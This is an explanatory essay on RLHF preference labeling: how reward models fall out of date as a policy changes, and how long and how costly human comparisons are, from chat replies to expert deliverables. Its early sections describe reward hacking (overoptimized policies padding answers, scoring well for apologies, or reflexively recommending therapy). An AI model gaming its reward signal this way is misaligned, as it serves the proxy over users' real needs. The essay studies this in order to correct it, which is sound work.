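# Can human preference labeling keep up with a changing AI model? Cost, throughput and turnaround

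## Why a reward model needs new human labels as the policy changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as "a helpful answer". People judge only a small sample of the outputs. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains using those predictions.

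*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots instead of text. Reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. The paper therefore used a reward model to stand in for the human judge, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. For the rest, the training signal is the model's prediction of what a person would have preferred, which can be wrong.

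### From two outputs to a training signal

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Before RLHF starts, the policy has usually learned to follow instructions by imitating examples that people wrote. RLHF then proceeds in four steps.

1. The policy writes two outputs to the same prompt.
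2. A *rater*, a person paid for the work, reads both and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a *comparison*, or preference label.
3. Engineers fit a *reward model* to thousands of comparisons. It is usually a language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score.
4. The policy answers many more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

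*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version at Anthropic in which the rater chats with the model, picks one of two replies at each turn, and continues from there. No rater takes part in step 4. At Anthropic, the reward model alone scored the policies' answers to about 506,000 training prompts, of which a language model had written 369,000.

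Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people turned out to be much more consistent at comparing than at giving absolute scores. That leaves a gap, since step 4 needs a number for a single output and no rater ever gave one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability of choice. It dates from 1952, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still treat it as the standard assumption:

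$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which is about 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Repeated choices of B pull the two scores together or reverse their order. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

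### How a rising score comes apart from quality

A reward model is fitted to data, so it is reliable mainly on outputs like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that, for reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted probabilities matched raters' choices very well on such outputs. Accuracy dropped among high-scoring outputs, partly because the dataset held few really good responses and partly because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

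Step 4 pushes the policy toward high-scoring outputs, including responses that the starting policy almost never wrote. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points to Anthropic's published curves, where the trained policy gave its responses on average more than $e^{25}$ times the probability that the starting policy gave them. That is a factor of about 70 billion, but a response of 250 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) reaches it if each token becomes only about 11% likelier. These small changes add up to outputs unlike any that a rater has judged. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reward model's failure to distribution shift, meaning that the model trains on one population of responses and then scores another.

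Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words to factual questions. The longer answer usually wins because it covers more of the question, so the reward model learns to add one point per 100 words. This rule is decent for answers of that length. But as the policy trains against the reward model, its answers grow to 300 words, then 500, then 900, most of it background that nobody requested. No rater has seen answers this long, so the reward model has no labels to correct the rule. It gives a 900-word answer 9 points and a crisp 200-word answer 2, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a more than 99.9% chance that a person prefers the long one. Raters shown both would mostly choose the short one.

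Researchers have seen such failures in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example and reports in a footnote that optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to training too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

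The general name is *overoptimization*: training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while real quality stalls or falls. (Some authors, Aouad and colleagues among them, define it more strictly and require that real quality falls.) Measuring it with people is expensive, because someone has to establish the true quality of the policy at many points along the way. Gao and colleagues got round this by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters, so that its verdicts counted as the truth by definition. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons and optimized policies against those. The gold score first rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

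$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the policy's distance from its starting point. (Precisely, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models assign probabilities.) The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into it, so that real quality peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The gold model never misjudges, by construction. Real raters do, so the experiment leaves out a further source of error.

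Collecting more labels at the start helps, but less and less as the number grows. Aouad and colleagues, who also used a large model in place of raters, went up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase therefore added less than the one before. In their theory, the number of comparisons also limits how far it is worth moving the policy. But the theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which outputs will matter. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when new pairs are collected as the policy changes.

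The reward score alone doesn't reveal overoptimization, because an overoptimized policy gets high scores, as a successful one does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to look for outputs with unusually high reward and weak independent support, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checks against held-out human judgements. Detecting overoptimization can therefore require new human work.

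### The relabeling loop

In the invented case, developers can fix the flaw by having raters choose between 900-word and 200-word answers and retraining the reward model on the results. Extra length then no longer raises the score. The policy has to raise its score some other way, quite possibly through another flaw in the reward model, so developers repeat the process. Bai and colleagues train the best policy they can, collect comparisons on its outputs, mix these with the existing comparisons, fit a new reward model to the whole set, train a new policy against it, and start again.

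*Relabeling* here means collecting new human comparisons on the outputs of an updated policy. The comparisons are *on-policy* data if those outputs come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term is stricter in reinforcement learning, where the data must come from the very latest version, while people who collect preferences use it loosely for data from the current family of models. Lambert identifies two main challenges with preference data: the need for it to be on-policy, and the cost and complexity of collecting it. Each challenge makes the other worse, because data that a team cannot use for training right away tends to become outdated.

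Judging old items again would correct some labels, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own raters only about 63% of the time. But ten more judgments on answers of 50 to 200 words give no information about answers of 900 words.

One-off, or *offline*, collection ends before the policy starts to change. Dong and colleagues found that most open-source projects still worked this way. Because such projects usually can't afford continuing human feedback, Dong and colleagues replaced the raters with a model trained on existing comparisons. Even InstructGPT was closer to one-off collection than its description suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that steps in their training process could be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

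Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all their labels at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels in that test came from the game's own score, so careless raters cannot explain the result. However, the agents started from random play, and a policy that starts that way probably changes more during training than a language model that already writes fluently.

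Bai and colleagues have the more relevant test. They trained two policies on helpfulness datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came almost entirely from the original model. The other drew a third of its comparisons from that model, a third from an improved version that wrote several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, and a third from policies inside the loop. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit was not just a matter of having more labels. (The raters themselves probably got better as the project went on, which muddies the result a little.)

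Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for repeated rounds. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, its final quality rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one stage to two therefore gains as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, neither of which they tested. Even recent labels leave some error, because scores contain random noise and selecting the highest scorers always selects some answers that scored well by luck along with the good ones.

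An alternative to relabeling is to keep the policy close to its starting point. Developers commonly do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score, and the penalty grows as the policy moves further away. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the policy's real quality at a given distance, although they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

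### What keeping up depends on

Anthropic collected comparisons in weekly rounds, as did Meta for *Llama 2* (2023). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the repeated procedure effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Whether it is too expensive or too slow depends on a few quantities.

A rater needs a certain time for each comparison, and that time has a price. Together with the number of suitable raters a developer can find, these limit the *throughput*, the number of usable labels that arrive per week. A label is *usable* if it survives quality checks and goes into training. Then there is the number of new labels that a correction takes, which may be a small fraction of the original dataset or a large one. *Turnaround* is the whole wait, from a new version of the policy to a reward model retrained on labels of its outputs. Roughly,

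$$\text{turnaround} = \frac{\text{labels needed}}{\text{throughput}} + \text{fixed delays}$$

where the fixed delays cover preparing the task, checking the labels and retraining. With made-up numbers, a correction that takes 10,000 labels, at 5,000 a week and with one week of fixed delays, is ready after three weeks.

Whether a three-week labeling turnaround is fast enough depends on how quickly the policy changes. Three weeks is enough if the policy takes two months to move beyond what its reward model can score reliably. If that takes only four days, the developer must either train against outdated scores, which lowers quality, or pause training until the labels arrive, which delays the work. Reward models can fall behind. Those in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) predicted later batches of comparisons correctly only 50–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

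Human labeling can keep up with a changing policy if people can judge enough of its new outputs, soon enough and at an affordable price, to keep the reward model accurate on them.

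## How long a person takes to compare two outputs

Published figures for how long a comparison takes measure different things. *Active time* is the time a rater spends reading and checking the two outputs and choosing between them. *Paid time* is the time the developer or its vendor pays for, which may also include training, instructions and waiting. *Elapsed time* runs from when a pair becomes available until the answer comes back, including nights, weekends and hours in a queue. Price depends on paid time. Turnaround depends on elapsed time, so it can be three days for a comparison that takes one minute of active time.

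Training can make the total working time much longer than the time spent comparing, especially when each comparison is quick. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts had a two-hour training session before judging 40 pairs each. The training added three minutes per pair, which is small compared with the 68 minutes each pair took. If each comparison had taken one minute, the same session would have quadrupled the working time. Developers aren't billed for all such time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on people who do this work in the United States, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the reasons they struggle to make ends meet.

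### Short chat replies

The cleanest measurement of active time comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of whether a language model can imitate one particular person's preferences. For this, the researchers logged everything their raters did on screen. The raters were 32 trained annotators from an in-house team. They judged two sets of conversations from the data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Each set had 21 raters (ten people did both), and each rater compared 100 pairs of replies and could answer "neutral". The conversations were three to five turns long. The researchers measured the time from opening an item to the last click on a rating, and removed every idle pause longer than 30 seconds.

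A judgement took 57.4 seconds on average for helpfulness and 56.2 for harmlessness. The medians were 47 and 48 seconds, so a minority of slow items pulled the averages up. At these speeds, each set of 2,100 judgements takes about 33 hours. The true figure may be slightly higher, since someone reading a long passage without touching the mouse can look idle.

He and colleagues then had the evaluators watch a replay of their own session and explain their reasoning aloud. This added about 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness. Each item then took between five and a half and just over six minutes in total, roughly six times as long as making the choice alone.

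Under a minute is fast for the amount of text involved. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, drew 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of the same Anthropic data, leaving out the longest tenth. The prompt and both replies together averaged 356 words. A person would have to read about 375 words a minute to finish that in 57 seconds. This comparison is rough because the two teams sampled different items, but de Langis and colleagues also found direct evidence that raters don't read everything. They blurred the text except where the rater's mouse was pointing, to record what each person looked at. Raters skipped more and more words towards the end of a reply, especially in the reply they went on to reject. They also went back and reread something in 54% of trials.

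With the text blurred, people took 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, or about 180 to 190 words a minute. Some participants in the pilot complained that the mouse slowed them down, so ordinary reading is probably faster.

### The Skywork team's record

Studies like these show how fast people can judge, but a labeling operation also has to keep going for months. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such operation in unusual detail. Skywork AI employed fewer than 20 trained annotators while building a family of openly available reward models. The annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. The team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, over roughly nine months.

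With 20 people, that output comes to 100 to 150 annotations per person per week, or 200 to 300 with ten people. Both rates are low. Even if every pair took the full five minutes, 3,000 pairs would need 250 hours, or 12.5 hours from each of 20 people. At one minute per pair, each person would need only 2.5 hours. Judging therefore cannot have filled 20 full-time jobs. Liu and colleagues do not give working hours, and the annotators may have been part-time. They also corrected the written guidelines that accompanied each pair, which probably took some of their time. Either way, multiplying the number of raters by their speed on a single pair would badly overestimate what such a team delivers.

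Labeling cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, or $200 to $2,100 per week. These figures are also uncertain, because some of the researchers labeled pairs themselves, unpaid, to speed up the work.

The work was also easier than relabeling usually is. The pairs came from existing public datasets, not from a policy in training. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, and annotators could discard a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. Language models checked many of the objective answers in advance. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Someone comparing fresh outputs without this help would probably need longer.

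### Longer and harder outputs

Reading speed gives a rough minimum for anyone who reads both outputs in full. At 250 words a minute, two answers of 250 words take two minutes, and two answers of 2,000 words take 16. Add everything else and the time in minutes is

$$t = \frac{w_A + w_B}{250} + c$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the lengths of the two outputs in words, and $c$ covers reading the prompt, rereading, checking facts and making up one's mind.

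*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) allows a check on this. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. Reading 900 words should take 3.6 minutes, and the median comparison took 5.2, which leaves a plausible 1.6 minutes for the ratings. But individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and the fastest implies reading about 500 words a minute even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator, who worked at a steady pace and had long training in rapid literary reading. The minimum therefore applies to ordinary readers, and choosing different raters can change it considerably.

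In early work on learning from comparisons, contractors working for Christiano and colleagues compared short video clips rather than text. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to judge a pair. An experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The average comparison in *WebGPT* (2021) took about ten minutes. WebGPT was an OpenAI language model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Raters read the first answer and its sources, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well each claim was supported. They did the same for the second answer, then compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. The average was ten minutes even though the intermediate steps were compulsory only 10% of the time for most of the project. The reward model learned only from the overall verdict. At ten minutes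 each, the project's 21,548 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. Contractors took about 15 minutes to research and write an answer themselves, so comparing two answers took about two-thirds as long as producing one.

Since then the outputs have become longer and more specialized, though code is a fairly mild example. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 software developers took an average of 7.8 minutes each to compare a pair of short programs, and one judgment in a hundred took more than 26 minutes. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes on average, while judging efficiency or security took about nine, partly because developers can test correctness by running the code. Three developers judged each pair, so each majority verdict took about 23 minutes of labor.

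Comparisons also take longer when they involve evidence outside the text. Raters in *PlaylistEval* (2026) chose between two answers about long videos, with the relevant footage shown beside the answers. The interface could underline the differences between the answers, and raters had to explain their choice in at least 20 words. Their median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes.

Multi-page research reports, which AI systems now write from dozens of sources, take even longer to compare. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encourage annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recorded the actual times in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Their experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on a scientific question. Ranking three reports involves three pairwise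 comparisons, which works out at 15 to 17 minutes each.

Ranking saves reading time because a person who ranks $k$ outputs reads each one once and produces $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Four outputs, for example, give six comparisons for four readings. But these comparisons are not independent. If the person misjudges one output out of three, two of the three comparisons may be wrong.

Comparing two pieces of professional work can take an expert over an hour. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, each with a real deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Specialists in the occupation then compared deliverables without knowing who or what had made them. Across the 220 tasks in the public subset, each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes, according to the project's monitoring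 software. Much of the extra time probably went into understanding the request and its reference files, which a grader needs to do only once. Professionals estimated that doing the task from scratch took them 404 minutes, so a first review took about 27% as long. OpenAI gathered nine comparisons per task for every model it tested. That comes to 1,980 comparisons, or around 2,000 hours of expert time, to evaluate each model, not to train it.

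To compare agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a rater may have to follow the whole record of what each one did. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on each record from τ-bench, a test of agents that serve customers, and 30 minutes on each from DA-Code, where agents write code to analyze data. They looked at one record at a time and only had to assess the verdicts of an AI judge that had already flagged suspected errors. Comparing two records could take 40 to 60 minutes, minus the time saved by having to understand the task only once. The 68 minutes in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* is close to this range, although those experts were comparing plans and code for testing agents, with the agents' source code and records as background.

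The last column below shows how many comparisons one person could make at these speeds in 30 hours of uninterrupted judging. Some of the times are averages and others are medians, so only the large differences mean much.

| What the rater compares | Source | Time per comparison | Comparisons in 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1–2 seconds | Christiano and colleagues | 3–5 seconds | 21,600–36,000 |
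| Short chat replies | He and colleagues | 56–57 seconds | about 1,900 |
| Stories of 450 words | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* | 5.2 minutes | about 350 |
| Short programs | *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* | 7.8 minutes | about 230 |
| Answers with web references | *WebGPT* | 10 minutes | 180 |
| Research reports, ranked in threes | Hwang and colleagues | 15–17 minutes | about 110–120 |
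| Professional deliverables | Patwardhan and colleagues | over 60 minutes | fewer than 30 |
| Plans and code for testing agents | *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* | 68 minutes | 26 |

A rater who gets through 1,900 chat comparisons would finish 26 of the agent comparisons in the same time. A single figure for "the time a label takes" is therefore useless without a description of the task. The time also need not stay fixed while a policy trains. If the policy learns to write longer answers, as in the invented example of the 900-word reply, each round of relabeling needs more hours for the same number of labels. (Meta's examples did grow longer while it was collecting data for Llama 2.)

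### Raters working against a timer

Some raters get less time than they would choose. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that people assessing Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the Guardian's account of a rater who worked on Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. About six months into her job, her limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more.

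If such a task has two responses, reading them takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. That left 26 minutes for checking facts and deciding under the old limit, and it leaves 11 under the new one. Halving the limit cuts that time by almost 60%, because the reading takes just as long.

A timer can also waste work. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a stint of online AI training in which software measured performance by task times and gave a task to someone else if the worker ran over, so the time already spent on it produced nothing. This is one person's recollection, and the tasks included image matching as well as reviews of AI output, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

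It seems obvious that haste must make labels worse, but the evidence is thin, and on the surface some of it points the other way. de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than raters who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. The share of words they had looked at was practically the same, 57% and 58%. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, too, the slower judgements were the less accurate ones. The majority of three developers scored 84.9% on correctness, where they were quickest, against 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. (The security score is low mostly because the developers called about three-quarters of those pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half right.)

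The likely explanation is that hard pairs take longer and also produce more errors and disagreement, so slow judgements look bad even if the extra time helped. To measure the effect of a shorter time limit, a study would have to give comparable raters the same pairs with different, randomly assigned limits, which none of these studies did.

Agreement between raters is also weak evidence that they read carefully. Two raters who both stop halfway through an answer may agree perfectly and both miss a false claim in its last paragraph. This is a particular concern for relabeling, which is meant to catch flaws that earlier labels did not cover. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of each response, which would take more time.

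Some projects try to keep annotators from rushing. Under the research-report guidelines, any pair that an annotator finishes in under three minutes is flagged, and the team collects that judgement again. WebGPT's contractors were paid by the hour instead of by the task, which removes one reason to rush but means the developer pays for any extra time they take.

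## What a comparison costs, and what experts add to the price

A rater who earns $15 an hour and spends one minute on a comparison gets 25 cents for it. The developer pays more for each label it trains on, because a vendor takes a share, several people may judge the same pair, and some of their answers aren't used to train the reward model. Two accurate figures for "the cost of a label" can therefore differ severalfold.

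*Rater's pay* is what the person making the judgement earns. The *vendor's price* is what the developer pays a vendor or platform for each judged item, and it covers the rater's pay plus recruiting, software, management and profit. The *price per usable label* is the total paid at that price divided by the number of usable labels. The *contract price* is the bill for the whole job, which can include rater training, trial batches and labels for experiments that contribute nothing to the final model.

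### From hourly pay to a usable label

The price per usable label depends on five things:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per item} \times (1 + \text{markup})}{\text{share kept}}$$

The markup is the vendor's added charge as a fraction of pay. The share kept is the fraction of items used in training.

Two examples with assumed inputs show how much experts add to the price. In both, three people judge each pair, the vendor adds 50% to their pay, and the developer keeps 80% of the pairs. Crowd raters who earn $15 an hour and take one minute per judgement cost $0.75 per pair in pay, or $1.13 with the markup. Dividing by 0.8 gives about $1.41 per usable label. Experts who earn $100 an hour and take 15 minutes per judgement cost $75 per pair in pay, or $112.50 with the markup, which comes to about $141 per usable label.

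The expert label costs a hundred times as much. The markup, the number of judgements and the share kept are the same in both cases, so they cancel, and only pay and time are left:

$$\frac{\$100}{\$15} \times \frac{15 \text{ minutes}}{1 \text{ minute}} = 6.67 \times 15 = 100$$

Time accounts for more of the gap than pay does. Filling in the other two combinations makes this easier to see.

| Price per usable label | 1 minute per judgement | 15 minutes per judgement |
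|---|---|---|
| Rater on $15 an hour | $1.41 | $21.09 |
| Rater on $100 an hour | $9.38 | $140.63 |

On the 15-minute task, replacing crowd raters with experts raises the price from $21 to $141. Even with crowd raters, the price has already risen from $1.41 to $21 because raters have more to read and check.

The crowd price of $1.41 assumes three judgements per comparison. Anthropic used one rater's choice per comparison, which would cut the price to $0.47. The hours in the formula are paid hours, which can include waiting. Anthropic's raters waited longer for the models that wrote several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, and Bai and colleagues raised the raters' pay after they pointed this out.

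The share of comparisons kept may fall as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference, since near-ties give a reward model little to learn from. Near-ties probably become more common as training goes on. Lambert notes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap Meta's raters saw between two responses shrank over successive batches of Llama 2 data. If the share kept falls from 80% to 40%, a usable label costs twice as much, even with raters' pay unchanged.

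### Prices for short texts

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports spending $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings, or about 17 cents per judgement. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged answers averaging about 50 words. Four workers compared each of 500 pairs, and four rated each of the 1,000 individual answers on a scale from 1 to 7. At the stated pay of $18 an hour, 17 cents buys 33 seconds of work, or less if the total includes Amazon's fee.

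The comparisons probably cost more than 17 cents each, because a rater has to read two answers instead of one. If cost is proportional to the number of answers read, a comparison cost 25 cents and a rating 12.5 cents. That ratio is close to what Bansal and colleagues paid for AI labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at about 1.3 cents per comparison and 0.6 cents per rating. With four workers comparing each pair, the human labels would have cost about $1 per pair, not counting any labels lost to ties.

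A simpler task costs less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $416 for labeling 5,000 German TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. Six paid raters read one comment at a time and answered two yes/no questions to decide whether it was hostile to immigrants. The median comment in the full collection was 14 words long. The total consisted of £234 in pay, at £9 an hour, and £77.92 in fees to Prolific, the platform that supplied the raters. The fees added 33% to the pay, compared with 50% in the worked cases, though Prolific mainly connects researchers with participants and a full-service vendor does more.

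The 8.3 cents is an average across comments that received different numbers of judgements. All six people judged each of the first 250 comments, three people judged each of the next 950, and one person judged each of the remaining 3,800. The total was 8,150 judgements at 5.1 cents each, so a comment with three judgements cost about 15 cents. The six people worked 26 paid hours in total, or about 11 seconds per judgement, which is too little time to compare two chat replies.

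Other published prices are calculated rather than taken from bills. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much cheaper it is to have a language model, rather than a person, compare two summaries of a Reddit post. For the human price, it uses Google Cloud's 2023 list price for text classification, which was $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit on average. The post and its two summaries came to 304 words, so a human label would cost $0.67. An AI label would cost $0.06 at the 2023 price of OpenAI's GPT-4, including judging each pair twice, once in each order.

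Neither figure is what the researchers spent, because their human labels came from an existing dataset and their AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2, not GPT-4. Lee and colleagues also note that they left out the cost of training raters and the difference between crowdworkers and experts. The list price is realistic in that it rises with length. At that price, comparing a 900-word answer with a 200-word answer would cost $2.42, not counting the prompt.

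*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports a price of ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators, or ¥2.1 per judgement ($0.88 and $0.29 at about ¥7.2 to the dollar). Each prompt had nine responses, which form 36 pairs, so a prompt should cost ¥226.8. But Li and colleagues put the cost at about ¥150, or ¥4.2 per pair. They don't explain the difference, though they may have allowed for the reading time that ranking saves.

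The discrepancy matters once it is multiplied by the size of the dataset. For the study's 18,500 prompts, human labels would have cost ¥2.8 million at the lower price and ¥4.2 million at the higher one, or very roughly $390,000 to $580,000. AI labels at ¥0.32 per prompt came to about ¥5,900, a little over $800. (Whether the AI labels are good enough to replace the human ones is a separate matter.)

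| Source | What a person judged | Cost per judgement | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | One short comment | $0.05 | Actual bill, including the platform's fee |
| Bansal and colleagues | One or two answers of about 50 words | $0.17 on average | Actual bill |
| Li and colleagues | Two responses to a prompt | about $0.29 | Stated price, converted from yuan |
| Lee and colleagues | A post and two summaries, 304 words in all | $0.67 | List price for classification |

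At $15 an hour and one minute per judgement, the assumed crowd rater would cost $0.38 per judgement with the markup, which is in the middle of this range. Much of Skywork's $0.10 to $0.70 per pair also falls there. Well under a dollar per judgement seems a safe estimate for short texts and ordinary raters, but each usable label can cost several times more.

### The $8 million estimate for Llama 2

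Large developers rarely publish what they pay for comparisons. Lambert writes that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which may be one reason. Meta described in some detail the 1.42 million comparisons it collected for Llama 2, but did not say what it paid for them.

The figure of about $8 million comes from Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, which Lambert published within days of the model's release in July 2023. In it he corrects his first post, which had put the cost at about $20 million in one place and $25 million in another, and explains that he had mixed up prompts and turns. Raters made a comparison at each turn of a conversation with the model, and each conversation had about four turns, so a given number of comparisons meant fewer conversations than he had assumed.

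The size of the correction is unclear. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, but a note on the original Interconnects post describes the error as a factor of two, which would leave $10 million. That post's summary still gives the $25 million figure. A later Interconnects post raised the estimate again, to $10–20 million or more, citing the Llama 2 numbers and "other rumors".

Dividing $8 million by 1.42 million comparisons gives $5.63 each, and the later estimate gives $7 to $14. None of these figures is evidence of what Meta paid per comparison. Lambert multiplied his idea of the market rate by the amount of data, so dividing by the amount of data mostly gives that rate back.

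Still, Lambert works in the field, and his idea of the market rate is about four times the $1.41 in the worked case. At $15 an hour, with one judgement per comparison and the same markup and share kept, $5.63 pays for 12 minutes. That is a long time to spend choosing between two chat replies, but in a conversation the annotator also has to think of and write the next message. Meta may have used people who were better paid than the average crowdworker, and vendors may also have charged more than 50% on top of pay.

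Interconnects estimated that the whole project cost $20–45 million. On these guesses, preference data made up 18–40% of the total, a large expense but one that a company of Meta's size can afford. At the expert price of $141 each, the same 1.42 million comparisons would have cost about $200 million.

### What experts charge

The rates that platforms advertise for experts vary widely, even within a single profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates each platform's median hourly rate from job adverts by companies that recruit people to train and test AI models. The table below gives the lowest and highest of these medians for adverts between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The last column applies the price formula to a 15-minute comparison, again assuming three judgements, a 50% markup and 80% kept.

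| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Price per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | $52–253 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | $28–198 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | $25–253 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | $42–155 |

The median rate across all platforms for mathematics and science roles open to US residents is $90 an hour. The $100 in the worked case is therefore plausible for an expert, but so are $40 and $180.

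These figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that benefits when the work looks attractive. It counts only adverts that state an hourly rate, and actual pay may differ from the advertised rate. Some of the spread probably comes from platforms hiring in different countries. The medians also depend on how the site groups the adverts. For example, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance combined is $300, which is higher than any platform's median for those fields separately. The adverts also cover expert work other than comparisons, such as writing problems, model answers and grading criteria, which may pay differently.

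News reports give even higher figures, usually because they describe the top of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on adverts offering attorneys $400 an hour, specialists in condensed-matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, where Hakimi and colleagues found their raters at £9 an hour, so demand seems to have moved towards more expensive work.

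At the prices in the worked cases, a relabeling round of 10,000 usable labels costs about $14,000 with crowd raters on short replies and $1.4 million with experts on 15-minute tasks. A well-funded developer could easily pay for the crowd round every week, but a weekly expert round would cost about $73 million a year. Even measuring a model's performance on professional deliverables is expensive. At $100 an hour, GDPval's grading would cost about $200,000 per model in pay alone.

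### Whether the expert premium buys better labels

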